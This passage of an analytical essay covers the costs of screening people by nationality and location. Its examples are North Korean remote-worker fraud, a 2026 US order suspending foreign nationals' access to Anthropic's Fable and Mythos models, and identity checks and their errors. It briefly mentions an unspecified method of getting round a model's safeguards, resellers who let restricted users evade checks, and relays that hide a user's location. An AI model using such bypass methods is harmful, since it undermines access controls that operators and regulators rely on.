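Employers face a similar problem with remote workers. North Korea earns money by placing programmers in foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, and paying them breaches US sanctions even if the employer doesn't know who they are. In December 2024, 14 North Koreans were indicted in federal court in St. Louis over such jobs. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) quotes an FBI statement that any company hiring fully remote IT workers has "more likely than not" hired or interviewed one of these workers.

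Korea JoongAng Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* reports that an employer named Kim interviewed candidates called Steven Smith, Jeremy Pierce and Rodney Gilyard, who all appeared to be Asian men. Kim withheld judgement because he "didn't want to be accused of racial profiling". The candidates were probably impostors, because the newspaper had chosen firms whose applicants later came under suspicion. But a Korean adopted by an American family called Smith would have looked just as suspicious.

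*Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) reports an estimate by the startup Endorsed. Even if half of all such applications really were North Korean, profiling would be hard to justify. If 500 of 1,000 applications came from North Koreans and 50 of the 500 honest applicants were of East Asian origin, a recruiter could reject everyone who looked East Asian, and 91% of the rejections would be correct (500 of 550). But the recruiter would have rejected all 50 honest East Asian applicants. Precision would also fall once the impostors hired other people to appear on camera.

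In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a law firm's advice to employers, Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) recommend looking at applicants' conduct, such as a stated location that doesn't match the IP address or a request to send the company laptop to a different address. They advise recruiters to check every applicant for these signals rather than single people out by accent, surname or apparent origin. Applicants have stronger legal protection than most online customers, because Title VII covers hiring and immigration law forbids employers to demand more documents than the work-permission check requires.

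There appears to be no published case of a specific Asian job applicant being wrongly rejected as a suspected North Korean. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because rejected applicants usually get a form letter or no reply, whereas Slack told users why they had lost their accounts. Proving the harm would require comparing rejection rates before and after firms introduced the screening, or submitting matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name or appearance.

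### The order of 12 June 2026

An operator that wants to avoid guessing can restrict everybody. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with two models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order to suspend foreign nationals' access arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was worried about a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the method minor.

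Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The Americans the order shut out were eligible under its test, so the false flag rate was 100%, and no restricted users were missed. Precision equaled the foreign share of the models' users, which may have been high.

Admitting only American addresses would not have worked. About 7% of people in the United States are not citizens, so even a perfect location check would have admitted roughly one foreign national for every 13 Americans. It would also have locked out Americans abroad. Language and clock settings are worse, because an immigrant in Ohio has a clock set to Ohio time and may write only in English. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their citizenship, but it would have had no way to check their answers.

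Identity documents would have helped only in part. Anthropic had been introducing identity checks since April, but it accepts driving licences, which foreign residents of the United States can also hold. A reliable test of citizenship would have required passports, and only about half of Americans have a valid one, so the company would still have excluded many eligible users.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who criticized the order's breadth. He called it "cartoonish" and pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while barring Britons from the models. A rule for foreign nationals treats a British nurse the same as a North Korean military programmer, so it excludes far more people who pose no danger than a rule about one country would.

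The government let a set of American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. The eligible Americans therefore regained access because the government lifted the rule, without anyone finding a way to tell them apart from foreigners.

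Employers may face the same problem if such an order returns. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify the foreign nationals among staff with access to the models. Employers have better records than Anthropic, but records of permission to work don't always show citizenship, and a manager in a hurry may guess it from names.

### What a passport shows

Identity checks can correct a wrong guess about where someone lives if the operator asks for the right document. Anthropic asks for an original government photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also ask for a live selfie. It doesn't accept photocopies, digital licences, expired documents or temporary paper ones. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number.

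A driving licence issued in Massachusetts is good evidence that a Chinese student lives in Boston, and the service doesn't need to learn her nationality. Her Chinese passport shows her nationality but not where she lives, so it is worse evidence for a rule about location or residence, even though it is usually harder to forge. Yet people who have just moved are likely to have only a passport, and their device clocks, payment cards and language settings are the most likely to point to their old country.

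In the imaginary service with 100,000 accounts, the time zone check flags 600 restricted users, 400 diaspora users and 94 others. If the service asks all of them for proof of where they live, and 90% of the eligible users but none of the restricted ones can supply it, it would ban 49 eligible users instead of 494, and precision would rise from 55% to 92%. If it instead asks for passports and bans anyone with one from the restricted country, and three quarters of the flagged diaspora users still have one, it would wrongly ban 300 of them and clear all the other eligible users. Precision would be 67%, slightly better than with no identity check, but everyone wrongly banned would be a diaspora user.

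Some users suspect that Anthropic does the latter. Besides the Russian in New Zealand, Meduza found people with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia who described similar problems. One user appealed without success. But Anthropic's regional policy does not mention nationality, and some people with Chinese passports passed the check even though China is also an unsupported country.

The New Zealand case suggested two explanations for a ban, either a rule against Russian passports without a foreign residence permit or the account having been opened in Russia. Under the second explanation, the evidence against the account may also have triggered the identity check, so the ban would follow the upload without the passport having caused it. The letter to the user in Georgia fits this explanation somewhat better because it mentions many signals and a human review. The speed of the bans fits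 an automatic rule better, unless the review took place before the upload.

The Chinese passports rule out only the simplest theory, that Anthropic rejects every passport from an unsupported country. Testing the other theories would require comparing Russians with holders of other passports whose accounts had shown the same signals. Anthropic could do this from its own records, but a few dozen volunteers with both a Russian passport and a foreign driving licence could not, because each account has a different history and Anthropic may weigh that too.

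If the passport did influence the decision, Anthropic's help page is misleading. It says the company will "only use your verification data to confirm who you are", but also that the company uses the data to meet legal and safety obligations. That is broad enough to include enforcing the regional rules, but a user deciding whether to upload a passport would probably not read it that way.

The checks raise privacy concerns even for people who pass. When Anthropic announced them, TechRadar reported worries about how the data would be stored and used. Persona, the company that runs the checks, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or train its models on them, but users still have to trust both companies. An exiled journalist who uses Claude under a pseudonym may reasonably refuse the check, and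 an operator that treats refusal as an admission would count her as a restricted user.

Others can't comply with the identity checks. Belarus stopped renewing passports at its embassies in 2023, so an exile who is afraid to go home may have only an expired one, which Anthropic refuses. Asylum seekers often have temporary papers. Restricted users with money can get around the checks more easily by buying access from a reseller who handles them.

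### When the location is right

Identity documents don't help people whom the service has located correctly. Hong Kong is not on Anthropic's list of supported regions, so a bank that uses Claude in New York and London has to withhold it from staff in its Hong Kong office, whatever passports they hold. A British analyst there can't use Claude for work that her London colleagues use it for, though she can use it again when she travels to the UK.

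The bank has to enforce this itself, because staff may connect through a relay in London that hides their location from Anthropic. It knows who works in which office, but an office is only a proxy for where someone is now. If the bank removes access by office, a Hong Kong analyst on a six-month posting to Singapore, a supported location, stays locked out, while a London banker visiting Hong Kong for a week keeps his access. Cutting off everyone who reports to a Hong Kong manager would be simpler but produce more mistakes. The people affected could at least ask their own IT department why, and it could check their travel records.
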